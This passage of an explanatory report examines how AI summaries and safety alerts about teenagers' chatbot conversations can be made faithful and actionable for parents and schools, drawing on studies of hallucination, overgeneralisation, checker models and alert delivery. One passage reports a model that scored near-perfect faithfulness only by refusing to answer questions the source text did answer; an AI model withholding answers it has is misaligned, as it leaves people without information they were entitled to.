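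According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread probably comes from whether studies count sentences or whole summaries, since a long summary with one wrong sentence has a low error rate per sentence but still counts as faulty.

### How rewriting changes severity

Some errors come from how language models rephrase text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. They tested the newest models in March 2025. In a typical example, a past-tense finding about one group of patients becomes a present-tense statement about patients in general.

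Summaries of medical abstracts by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the originals, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did this much less. For full medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as summaries written by experts. Five of the six models asked to be accurate produced more broad conclusions than when they were simply asked for a summary.

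Scientific abstracts are very different from a teenager's messages, and some of the broader wording may have been harmless. But the same broadening would turn "Maya said she had skipped lunch for two weeks" into "Maya skips lunch", which makes a recent change sound like an established habit.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4-nano and a Claude 4.5 model, to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. On average, 30% to 49% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as less certain. The percentages are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain.

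The changes also built up when a model rewrote its own output. The Claude model had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. This is a good reason to write Maya's weekly summary directly from the log instead of from seven daily summaries. Software that shortens an old summary to fit a phone notification adds another rewrite.

### How small error rates add up

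Suppose each sentence in a summary has a 2% chance of containing an error, and that an error in one sentence doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that a given sentence is correct is 0.98, so the chance that all ten sentences in a summary are correct is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Maya's parent therefore has about an 18% chance of receiving a summary with at least one error. Over 52 weeks, that comes to nine or ten faulty summaries. A school counsellor who received weekly summaries for 300 students would get about 55 faulty ones every week.

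Real errors probably cluster, because a model that mistakes the battle scene for a real threat may get several sentences wrong at once. If errors always came in pairs, about five of Maya's summaries a year would be faulty, but each would be more misleading. Many errors will also be trivial. If 44% of errors were serious, as in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about four summaries a year would contain one. These figures exclude omissions.

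Shorter summaries contain fewer errors. At the same error rate, a two-sentence summary has a 4% chance of containing an error, or about two faulty summaries a year. It also has less room for the facts a parent needs, so designers have to choose more carefully what to keep.

### Fields, quotations and "not enough information"

Fixed fields reduce the number of things a model can leave out of a summary or confuse. The fields for Thursday could be what Maya said, what the chatbot replied, when it happened, whether it was part of a story, and what remains unknown. Separate fields for Maya and the chatbot make wrong attribution less likely. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes an instruction for a model to distinguish what the user stated or decided from what the assistant suggested, and to keep anything uncertain or hypothetical marked as such. A designer could use similar wording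 for free-text summaries.

In one series of experiments on structured notes, Asgari and colleagues had the model fill in set fields and revised several of its instructions over successive rounds. Serious omissions across 25 notes fell from 61 to none, and hallucinations fell from four to three. Because the instructions also changed, the fields alone may not explain the improvement.

In another experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Serious hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, and serious omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a structured prompt without that step. A newer model might handle the extra step better, but a designer should test the step before assuming it helps.

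Fixed fields may leave no place for important facts. They can also lead the model to guess. If a form has a box for "mood", the model is likely to fill it in even when Maya has only asked about fractions.

Short quotations help keep a summary from making a problem sound more or less serious than it does in the log. Quoting Maya's "skipped lunch" prevents the summary from changing it to "stopped eating", and software can easily check that the quoted words appear in the log under her name. But quotations, like flagged excerpts, reveal her phrasing and can mislead without context, so a reasonable compromise is to quote only the few words the parent's decision depends on.

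A model should also be allowed to write "not enough information" when the log doesn't contain the answer to a question. Without that option, it may make up a plausible answer. It should state exactly what is unknown, as in "The conversation does not show whether Maya is eating other meals." A parent could easily take a bare "No other concerns" to mean that someone had checked.

Telling a model not to make things up can also make it leave out information that the log contains. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) examined such instructions and found that ChatGPT-5-mini got nearly perfect faithfulness scores in some tests, but only because it refused to answer questions that the text did answer. A weekly report that always read "not enough information" would also be perfectly faithful by this measure. Developers therefore need to measure what summaries leave out whenever they try to reduce made-up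 content.

### A second model or a person as checker

A second model can compare each summary with the log before the overseer sees it. Such checkers are fairly good at spotting text that shouldn't be there, but poor at noticing what is missing. Fox and Markham's team tested this with 500 pairs of medical notes, each made up of a correct note and one with a single error. They had a model judge the notes in eight different ways. It ranked the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would achieve 50%.

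Rewording the question and asking the model several times didn't solve the problem. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, so it missed nearly two-thirds of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. Another detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, and it also named the missing fact.

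Ramnath and colleagues also found that GPT-5 detected missing turns with a balanced accuracy of 83% when it checked a conversation turn by turn. At detecting changed meaning, GPT-5 scored 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%, both close to guessing. A second model therefore can't be relied on to catch "stopped eating" in place of "skipped lunch".

Specialised checkers may do better. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a small model to detect unfaithful text and explain its decisions. Across 12 tasks, it outperformed much larger models, including GPT-5.2. A company could run a model of that size on its own computers instead of sending Maya's messages to another firm. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that a checker agreed with people more often when given examples of errors people had already labelled.

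The extra cost can be small. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) built a system that finds likely omissions in summaries of medical records in under 20 seconds, for $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. At that price, checking a weekly summary would cost about $1.60 to $6.80 a year. However, the system learned what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before language models became common. No comparable archive of good summaries for parents exists, so someone would have to create one.

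People should also compare a sample of summaries with the original logs. The sample has to include conversations that the summaries left out, or the reviewers will miss the same omissions as the parents. Reviewers also need written standards, given how much the results of the medical audit changed with the instructions. They will still miss some errors. In an earlier experiment that Fox and Markham's team cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients noticed only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

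Having people check samples also intrudes on privacy, because a stranger reads conversations that even Maya's parent can't see. A company can reduce this intrusion by using invented conversations and logs from volunteers, with names removed. Invented conversations may be tidier than real ones, so the company would still need some real logs to test how the system handles slang, jokes and half-finished thoughts.

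### Links to evidence when the transcript is hidden

The most direct safeguard is to link each claim to the passage it came from. Maya's parent could tap "skipped lunch for two weeks" and see her message from 23:40. With these links, the parent can correct an error without trusting another model, and Maya can show that a summary is wrong.

Many people don't use such links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found in a user study that people hovered over or opened references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. With ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which 42.1% of participants who saw citations checked at least one. Those who checked more tended to trust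 the answers less, perhaps because checking revealed problems or because suspicious people check more.

A parent who reads that their child has stopped eating has a much stronger reason to check the source than someone asking a chatbot a general question. For routine summaries, though, links to the log may do little except make the report look reliable. They also can't reveal omissions, because anything the summary leaves out has no link.

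Links conflict with privacy more than the other safeguards do. A family may choose a summary so that the parent doesn't read Maya's messages, but every link opens part of the transcript. With a link on each of ten sentences, a curious parent could reconstruct much of the week. There are several ways to keep most of the benefit:

- *Open one passage at a time.* The parent can open only the passage behind a claim that affects a decision, and Maya can see that her parent has opened it.
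- *Let Maya check first.* She receives the summary with all its links, while her parent receives it without them. Maya can add a correction, which appears beside the original sentence so that she can't simply delete an unwelcome fact. An urgent warning shouldn't wait for her reply.
- *Ask someone else to look.* If Maya and her parent disagree about a summary, a school counsellor or another adult they both trust can read the passage and tell them whether the summary is right.
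- *Show the result of an automatic check.* The report could state that a claim rests on one message from Maya, sent at 23:40 on Thursday, without displaying the message. The parent then has to trust the checker, which may have missed a change in meaning.

For Maya, the best arrangement would probably combine the first two. Routine summaries would have links that only she could open. If a summary showed a serious concern, her parent could open the linked passage after talking with her, or immediately if she might be in danger.

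Like a flagged excerpt, the passage needs some surrounding text and the chatbot's reply. A summary should cover the reply too, although four of the eight parents who asked Driscoll and colleagues for summaries wanted them to cover what their child had typed.

Links also stop working when the company deletes the log, so the system should keep the passage behind each claim for at least as long as the summary exists.

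## Wording a report so that a layperson can act on it

A summary can be faithful to the log and still leave a parent unsure what to do. A parent who reads "Maya said she had skipped lunch for two weeks" may wonder when she said it, whether anyone has responded, and whether to call a doctor or wait until the evening. An actionable report covers what happened, when, how serious and how certain it is, what the AI replied, and what anyone has already done. It also includes what the overseer should do now, by when, and where to get help.

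### Evidence from other kinds of warning

Most of the evidence for these elements comes from warnings about other dangers, such as floods, disease and bad weather. It is a reasonable guide to wording, but it doesn't show how parents respond to an alert about a chatbot.

In a 1990 review of research on emergency warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded that people respond best to a message that specifies the danger, the place, the time, the source and what to do. They also found that people usually look for confirmation before they act. After a flood warning, they can ask a neighbour or turn on the radio. A parent who gets a vague alert about their daughter may search her phone for confirmation. A report can make this less likely by describing what she wrote and stating whether a trained person has read it.

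A report should state how serious a concern is separately from how likely it is to be true, because a serious concern can be unlikely. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that people review every chat the company's software flags for suicide or self-harm, and that the company still alerts the parent if the teen's intent is ambiguous. A parent needs to know whether the reviewer found a clear statement or an ambiguous one.

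Words such as "likely" are a poor way to express certainty. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of sentences from climate reports took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the scientists intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range appeared beside the words. A percentage on its own can also mislead. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Anyone who puts a percentage in an alert therefore has to explain what it is a percentage of.

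*Natural frequencies* do this by giving counts of cases instead of percentages. In the earlier example of 50,000 conversations, only nine of the system's 59 alerts, or about three in 20, concerned a real need. Many parents who read instead that the system has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would conclude that an alert is almost certainly right.

A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24% of people solved problems of this kind when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given percentages. Since most people still got the answer wrong, the report should print only the calculated result, such as "about three in 20 alerts like this turn out to need action".

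The strongest case for including instructions comes from a small experiment that Howard Leventhal and colleagues published in 1965. They gave Yale students booklets recommending a tetanus vaccination. Some students also got a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to work out when they could go. About 28% of the students with this plan got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those without it. A more frightening booklet did not get more students vaccinated. A meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. When people weren't convinced of this, strong fear tended to produce defensive reactions such as denial. An alarming alert with no instructions could have the same effect on a parent.

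The reason to include the AI's reply is that a parent can't assume the chatbot has already pointed their child towards help. In product tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the chatbot failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where experts thought it should.

### What parents and psychology experts wanted

Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked parents and experts in developmental psychology what a notification should contain. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 of their conversations with Character.AI characters. The researchers removed identifying details and chose eight excerpts. In one, a character comforts a lonely teenager who has been bullied. In another, a teenager and a character based on the fictional hero Percy Jackson act out waking up together.

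For the main study, the researchers interviewed eight parents and 13 experts, all in the United States, by video between May and August 2025. An "expert" was someone with a relevant degree or work experience. Ten of the 13 experts had no children, and four completed only part of the study. Each participant received no more than four of the eight excerpts, because discussing all eight had taken more than four hours in five pilot interviews with experts. Participants voiced their thoughts as they read and noted benefits and concerns. The researchers then asked how serious each risk was and what the system should do about it.

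Participants wanted notifications to help parents understand and discuss what had happened. One parent asked for an overview of what the chat was about, what was becoming inappropriate and what the system had flagged. Another wanted an explanation of why it was inappropriate, along with questions to ask the child. One expert suggested reporting how often a behaviour had recurred, and another suggested including a risk level and advice on discussing the problem. Several participants wanted guides for starting sensitive conversations, and one father thought even a quick summary would give parents a starting point without overwhelming them.

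One parent proposed colour codes such as "code purple", but these would help only parents who had learned what each colour meant. Parents can understand a plain request such as "please talk with her today" without learning a code.

Participants generally did not want notifications to be raw transcripts, but just over half of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted full transcripts to review afterwards. A parent could want both a short alert and the option to read more. Length may also have influenced the answers, since some of the donated conversations took up to 40 minutes to read, while the parents in Driscoll's study saw only single exchanges.

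Parents and experts disagreed more about when to notify parents. Parents tended to react to a single event, such as one mention of suicide, and many also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. Experts looked for patterns over time and preferred to involve parents only in a crisis. One warned that automatic alerts could damage trust between parent and child. Another argued that no teenager would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents, because "they'd feel like they're just being monitored". A third would involve parents only as a last resort, since strict rules could backfire with teenagers. Experts also worried that some parents would overreact or lack the skills to help.

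Even so, these experts would notify parents about serious danger. One thought that a mention of suicide should lead to a report, as it would in a counselling session. Another would have the AI respond to a passing mention of self-harm with a hotline number, and notify the parents if the teenager kept mentioning it. For ordinary sadness or loneliness, the experts preferred the AI to suggest professional help or encourage the teenager to talk to someone.

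Maya's case falls between these positions. She did not mention suicide and sent only one message about lunch, but that message described two weeks of behaviour. None of the eight excerpts centred on eating, so the study doesn't show what the experts would have done. Their reasoning supports an alert limited to the lunches, with wording that helps her parent stay calm.

The study included no interviews with teenagers about alerts, and no one in it received a real alert. The warning about trust is therefore a professional judgement, though it fits the surveys in which monitored students reported holding back their thoughts. Because the sample was small and self-selected, it is better evidence of what a notification might contain than of how many parents want each element.

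### Two ChatGPT notifications

While its testers posed as a 13-year-old, the Youth AI Safety Institute received two notifications from ChatGPT for Teens. The first, on 28 August 2026, reported a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm". The second, on 11 September, reported that the child had discussed behaviours that "may be associated with disordered eating". Both named the child and the type of risk, and correctly used "may" to show uncertainty.

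Neither gave a time for the conversation beyond "recently", which could mean an hour ago or several days ago. Before the teen version launched, one notification reached the testers three days after the first serious message. The parent therefore can't tell whether the danger has already passed.

The first notification also described "a prompt", which some parents won't recognise as a message their child typed. The phrase doesn't make clear whether the message was a single remark or part of a long conversation, a difference that mattered to the experts interviewed.

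OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a notification may include a brief description of the type of concern, information about an account deactivation, and support resources, but never the conversation. Trained staff review concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI sends a notification, and knowing this can help a parent decide how seriously to take it.

OpenAI protects teenagers' privacy by not showing parents what their children wrote, but it could add some facts with little loss of privacy. Including "Thursday, shortly before midnight" and "ChatGPT suggested talking to a trusted adult" would reveal almost nothing more about Maya. Adding that she had skipped lunch for two weeks would reveal more, but her parent needs that fact to know what to ask about.

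### Helping parents start the conversation

OpenAI advises parents who receive a notification to check in, ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help them contact a professional, a crisis helpline or someone they trust. It also advises calling emergency services if there may be an immediate threat. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't suggest what a frightened parent could say.

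The company offers much more to friends and relatives of adult users. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* is for people whom an adult has chosen to be notified about a possible suicide risk. It suggests opening lines, such as "I care about you, and I wanted to check in." It recommends asking plainly about suicide and says research shows that this does not increase suicidal thoughts. It also warns against minimising the person's feelings or using guilt, covers what to do if the person won't talk or can't be reached, and recommends ending the conversation with a plan to check in again.

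Most of this would help a parent too, but the suggestion to keep the conversation general at first needs care. If Maya has received the same alert, a vague "How are things?" could seem like a trap.

OpenAI's *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* suggests asking teenagers, before anything goes wrong, how they would want a parent to respond to a safety alert. Maya might ask her parent to speak to her alone and not to tell her aunt. Her family could add this to the terms they agree on before monitoring starts.

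Meta attaches expert advice to its alerts about Instagram searches. A parent who taps the notification sees a full-screen message describing the repeated searches, and can then open the advice. The message describes the behaviour more clearly than a topic alone would. Meta also promises expert resources with its alerts about Meta AI conversations.

Meta's separate guide for parents, published in March 2024, recommends listening without rushing to offer solutions, asking directly about suicide, keeping dangerous items away from the teenager and arranging further care. The instruction about dangerous items is an important addition to OpenAI's short advice. However, the guide lists the ten-digit number that the US suicide lifeline used before adopting 988 in 2022. The old number still works, but 988 is easier to remember in a crisis, so companies should review contact details regularly.

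Meta's *11 conversation starters to help you talk to your teen about AI* (2026) gives parents questions to ask on ordinary days. They can ask about the most useful thing AI has helped their teenager with, whether the teenager has ever turned to AI because it felt easier than asking a person, and whether the teenager would show them how they use it. Each question comes with a tip. For example, Meta advises parents who ask whether their teenager would tell them about an upsetting reply from AI to promise not to "freak out", and to avoid pressing if the answer is vague.

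These questions might make it easier for Maya to mention the lunches herself, but they would be a slow response to Thursday's alert. A parent with an urgent concern needs OpenAI's direct questions more than a discussion of what AI is good for. Both companies drew on outside experts, but neither describes testing whether parents who read the guidance handle the conversation better.

### Rewriting the alert about Maya

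A poor alert about Thursday's conversation might read:

> HIGH RISK ALERT. We recently detected a prompt from Maya related to disordered eating. Risk score: 30%. Please take appropriate action.

A better one, arriving before breakfast on Friday, would read:

> Please find a private moment to talk with Maya today. At 23:40 on Thursday, she told the chatbot she had skipped lunch for two weeks and asked it not to tell anyone. It suggested talking to an adult she trusts. Nothing she wrote points to immediate danger, but we don't know why she is skipping lunch or whether she is eating other meals. Of every 20 families who received an alert about missed meals, about 12 found that their child needed help. A trained reviewer read the conversation at 00:30. We have sent this message to Maya too, but have not contacted anyone else. You could start by saying, "We both got the message about your lunches.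 You're not in trouble. What's been happening?" Try to listen before you suggest anything. If she is also missing other meals or losing weight, call her doctor today. If you still don't know the reason by Monday, call the doctor anyway. If she has fainted, has chest pain or talks about hurting herself, call emergency services now. In the US, you or Maya can call or text 988 at any hour for crisis support.

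| Poor alert | Better alert | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "HIGH RISK ALERT" | A request to talk today | It gives the parent a task and a deadline. It also reveals little to anyone who sees the first line on a locked phone. |
| "Recently" | The day and time | The parent knows how long ago Maya wrote the message. |
| "A prompt … related to disordered eating" | What Maya said, including her request for secrecy | The log contains no diagnosis. Knowing about the request helps the parent raise the subject gently. |
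| "Risk score: 30%" | What remains unknown, and a count of families | The parent could mistake 30% for a measure of severity. |
| Nothing about the reply | The chatbot's suggestion | The parent knows what advice Maya has already received. |
| Nothing about earlier steps | The review, and who has the message | The parent knows that a person has checked it and that no doctor or school is already responding. |
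| "Appropriate action" | An opening line, and signs that call for a doctor or an ambulance | A parent without training may not know what is appropriate. |
| No source of help | A doctor, emergency services and 988 | The parent doesn't have to search for help while frightened. |

The figure of 12 in 20 is invented. A company could get a real one by asking families what they found after an alert, and should leave the sentence out until it has one. Even a real figure would depend on which families replied.

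The better alert is more than five times as long as the poor one, and a parent may read only the beginning, so the request comes first and the facts about Thursday come next. If Maya had mentioned fainting, the instruction to get emergency help would have to come first.

### Reporting a quiet week

Suppose the system flags nothing the following week. A poor report would read:

> All clear! Maya used AI safely this week. No concerns detected.

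Her parent might conclude that she was eating lunch again, although she may simply have stopped mentioning it to the chatbot. A better report would read:

> Maya used the chatbot for 4 hours and 40 minutes this week, never after 22:00. We sent you no alerts. We check only this chatbot, and we miss about one in ten of the conversations that need attention. A week without alerts doesn't mean an earlier problem has gone away. You don't need to do anything about this report. If you are worried about Maya for any other reason, we suggest talking with her.

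The miss rate comes from the invented system with 90% sensitivity, and a real company would have to measure its own. The report gives only the time figures the family agreed to share, because a quiet week doesn't justify revealing what Maya wrote about.

"We sent you no alerts" is also safer than "no concerns detected", because it would still be true if the system had withheld a report from a dangerous parent and sent it to someone else. The wording should stay the same every week so that the parent can't learn anything from a change in it.

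A report also has to distinguish a week with no alerts from a week with nothing to check. Meta's topic list, for example, shows no topics if a teen has not used Meta AI, but it shows the message "No topics available yet" if the teen's messages were too short or lacked enough context to classify. A parent could easily take that message to mean the teen hadn't used the chatbot. Writing "Maya did not use the chatbot this week" or "We could not check this week's conversations", as appropriate, would prevent the confusion.

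A quiet report is somewhat reassuring. Suppose the ten conversations that need action each week come from ten different students among the 2,800. Before any reports go out, a given family has a 1 in 280 chance of being one of the ten. If the system finds nine of the ten and sends false alarms to 50 other families, about 2,740 families receive a quiet report, and one of them has a child whose conversation needed action. A family with a quiet report therefore has a chance of about 1 in 2,740. These odds don't apply to Maya, whose parent already knows about the missed lunches, and they don't include children who are in trouble but never tell the chatbot.

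## Getting an alert to someone who can respond

Even a well-worded alert is useless if it never reaches an adult who can help. For an alert about Maya's lunches to help her, seven steps have to succeed. Her family must link its accounts, software must detect the conversation, a reviewer must confirm the concern, and the company must send a message. Her parent then has to see the message, understand it and act on it.

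### How losses multiply

Imagine 1,000 teenagers who each have a conversation that needs an adult's attention. Some drop out at every step:

| Step | Share that gets through | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The family has linked accounts | 20% | 200 |
| Software detects the conversation | 90% | 180 |
| A reviewer approves an alert | 95% | 171 |
| The message arrives | 98% | 168 |
| The parent sees it within an hour | 88% | 147 |
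| The parent understands it | 90% | 133 |
| The parent asks the child about it directly | 76% | 101 |

The share that gets through the whole path is

0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.76 ≈ 0.10.

The 88% and 76% come from a parent survey described below, and the other figures are invented. Six of the seven steps work fairly well, yet only one teenager in ten gets a direct conversation with a parent. Perfect detection would raise the total from 101 to 112, while doubling the share of families with linked accounts would raise it to 202.

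Each percentage applies only to the teenagers who reached that step, so the percentages can be multiplied even if the steps affect one another. But the result is an average, and the path may fail most often for the teenagers who most need it, because those with something to hide may be less likely to accept a link.

Delays add up in a similar way. If Maya writes at 23:40, a reviewer reads the conversation at 00:30 and her parent sees a silent message at 07:00, the parent finds out after seven hours and 20 minutes, and the review accounts for only 50 minutes of that. That delay is safe in Maya's case, but a teenager planning suicide that night needs an alert that wakes someone up.

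### How few families link accounts

The available figures suggest that most families never take the first step of linking a parent's account to their teenager's. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the country and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. The Washington Post reported that at the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram used its parental supervision.

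Adoption may have grown since then. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), the number of US teens enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year. Meta gives no starting figure, so the share of teens enrolled could have risen from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 45%.

OpenAI has not published the number of linked ChatGPT accounts. Torney and Radesky ask for this figure, among others, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They argue that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

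Surveys of parents give a much higher figure. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, 2025) cites a finding that 72% of parents used some tool to oversee or limit their child's smartphone use in 2020. But that figure includes parents who only set a bedtime on the phone, and they will get no alert from a chatbot.

### How ChatGPT alerts reach parents

Either the parent or the teen can send the invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI says it may then take a few hours before it can send notifications. A teen can link to only one parent at a time, so a second parent receives no notifications. The teen can unlink at any time. OpenAI tells the parent, but safety notifications stop. The system also doesn't cover teens who use ChatGPT without signing in.

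Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teen's. If software flags one of the teen's conversations and trained reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out.

Since 13 July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it bans a linked teen's account for violent activity. It intends to exclude fiction, gaming and general anger, so Maya's battle scenes should not cause an alert. In August it added alerts for conversations about disordered eating. Maya's message about lunch could qualify if a reviewer thought it might signal a health concern. These alerts cover only ordinary chats, not Work or Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that carry out longer tasks and write software.

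OpenAI says it tries to review safety notifications in under an hour for Trusted Contact, its feature for adults. On its help page for parents, it gives no target and warns that notifications are not real-time monitoring. When the parental alerts began in September 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that they would probably arrive hours after the software flagged a conversation. Independent testers later waited three days for one. Even if OpenAI reliably reviewed parental alerts within an hour, that hour would not include the time before a parent looks at the phone.

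It is less clear what happens if no parent responds. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. To know whether it has reached a parent, the company needs some sign that they have seen the alert, but its help page describes no way for them to confirm this. A button marked "I've seen this and I'm with her" would be a simple addition.

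### How Meta's alerts work

In July 2026, Meta began sending alerts about conversations with its chatbot to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. It plans to extend the alerts worldwide by the end of the year. A dedicated AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones. Meta says people will review flagged conversations while it improves its detection, so the human review may not be permanent.

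Meta's alerts do not include the teen's exact message (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*). Meta has not announced a target for how quickly they should arrive. The alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, so Maya's missed lunches would probably not trigger one.

Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services when a user of any age seems at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025. It has not said how many of those people were in danger when help arrived, or how many resented the visit.

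### How school alerts work

A school that buys GoGuardian's Beacon decides which staff receive its alerts. It can set a different list for each level of severity and time of day, so an alert might go to a counsellor at noon but a safety officer at midnight. The lists also allow *escalation*, passing an alert to another person when the first doesn't respond or can't deal with it. For the most serious category, signs that a student is actively planning suicide, GoGuardian (2021) offered an optional team of specialists who could review and escalate alerts at any hour, but schools without that service had to arrange their own cover.

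Beacon also covers AI chatbots. GoGuardian (2026) announced that from late July administrators would be able to read students' messages to AI tools and the replies. School staff may therefore see far more than a parent who receives an alert from ChatGPT or Meta.

AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) describes how Gaggle handles alerts in Vancouver, Washington. The software sends a screenshot to a Gaggle reviewer, who alerts the school if the problem looks serious. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle calls school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

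The same investigation showed how quick access can compromise privacy. Reporters who requested records from the district received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents because anyone with a link to a screenshot could open it. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then because emergency contacts often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to read them quickly.

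Human review is far from universal. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students. Twelve advertised monitoring around the clock, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers.

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Beacon | Gaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No published target for parents | No published target | Immediate alerts, according to the company | Review first, then a phone call if danger seems imminent |
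| Cost | No separate charge | No separate charge | Price on request | $162,000 contract in Lawrence, Kansas; about $328,000 for three years in Vancouver |
| Accuracy | No published rates | No published rates | Too few public alerts to judge | Officials in Lawrence judged almost two-thirds of incidents to be nonissues |
| Who reads the conversation | Company reviewers | Company reviewers | School staff, and company specialists in some cases | Company reviewers and school staff, and sometimes police |

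The Vancouver contract costs about as much as employing one extra counsellor. A district that can afford only one of the two has to consider who would answer the alerts.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that, when its software detects a possible risk, asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, staff receive an email and a text message while the chatbot asks standard questions about the problem's severity, gives a crisis number and helps the student write a safety plan. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours. Asking first could spare many students a false alarm, but a suicidal student who denies the risk might wait a day for help.

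### What parents do after an alert

Burke's study is the best evidence on the last three steps. Between December 2022 and June 2023, it surveyed 217 parents who paid for MMGuardian, an app that monitors a child's messages, searches and social media. All had recently received an alert about suicide risk, and most completed the survey within two days of the alert.

About 70% of the parents said they had opened the alert within five minutes, and 88% within an hour. For 32%, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. In response, 76% asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts. About a third looked for dangerous items at home and locked them away. Nearly a third restricted the child's phone or other device, which a child could easily see as punishment for being unhappy.

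About 62% of parents said the alert had improved their relationship with the child overall, and 35% said it had no effect. But about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them. The researchers didn't ask the children, who might have answered less favourably.

These parents were probably quicker and more attentive than most. They had chosen to pay for monitoring, about two-thirds had a child already in treatment, and more than half had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves. The researchers also excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, so the results leave out the most obvious false alarms. Participants had received an average of 15 suicide alerts each since subscribing, so their speed suggests that repeated alerts had not made them all stop looking. However, parents who had stopped looking were unlikely to have answered the survey.

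Of the 186 parents who shared responsibility for the child, 18% said they and the other adult largely disagreed about how serious the risk was and what to do about it. Families can settle some of these disagreements before an alert arrives.

### What happens after a school alert

Schools can respond quickly only when someone is at work. A school year of 180 seven-hour days comes to 1,260 hours, or about 14% of the year. GoGuardian (2019) reported that 80% of the Beacon notifications needing action in its pre-launch trial came during school hours, which leaves one in five for evenings, weekends and holidays. The trial took place before students had chatbots to talk to late at night, so the share outside school hours may now be higher.

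In December 2024, The New York Times described two police visits that followed alerts at night. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old wrote to a friend that she planned to overdose. The alert reached the school's head counsellor, who sent it to the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother before dawn. The girl had already taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to hospital. In the other case, officers woke a 17-year-old because of a poem she had written years earlier. A phone call to the 17-year-old's parents would probably have settled the matter, but the girl in Neosho could have died if a call had gone unanswered.

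Police involvement can also lead to compulsory treatment. The Associated Press investigation that described the arrest in Tennessee also reported that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These hospitalisations may have prevented some suicides, but they may also have taught some frightened students never to write down such thoughts again, and the total doesn't show how often either happened.

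*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND, examined how schools use this monitoring. The researchers interviewed school staff, parents and advocates, among others, and concluded that monitoring could help schools find at-risk students whom adults would otherwise miss. K-12 Dive reports that interviewees worried about sensitive data, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy. In an interview about the report, RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024) warns that the programs could also harm vulnerable students.

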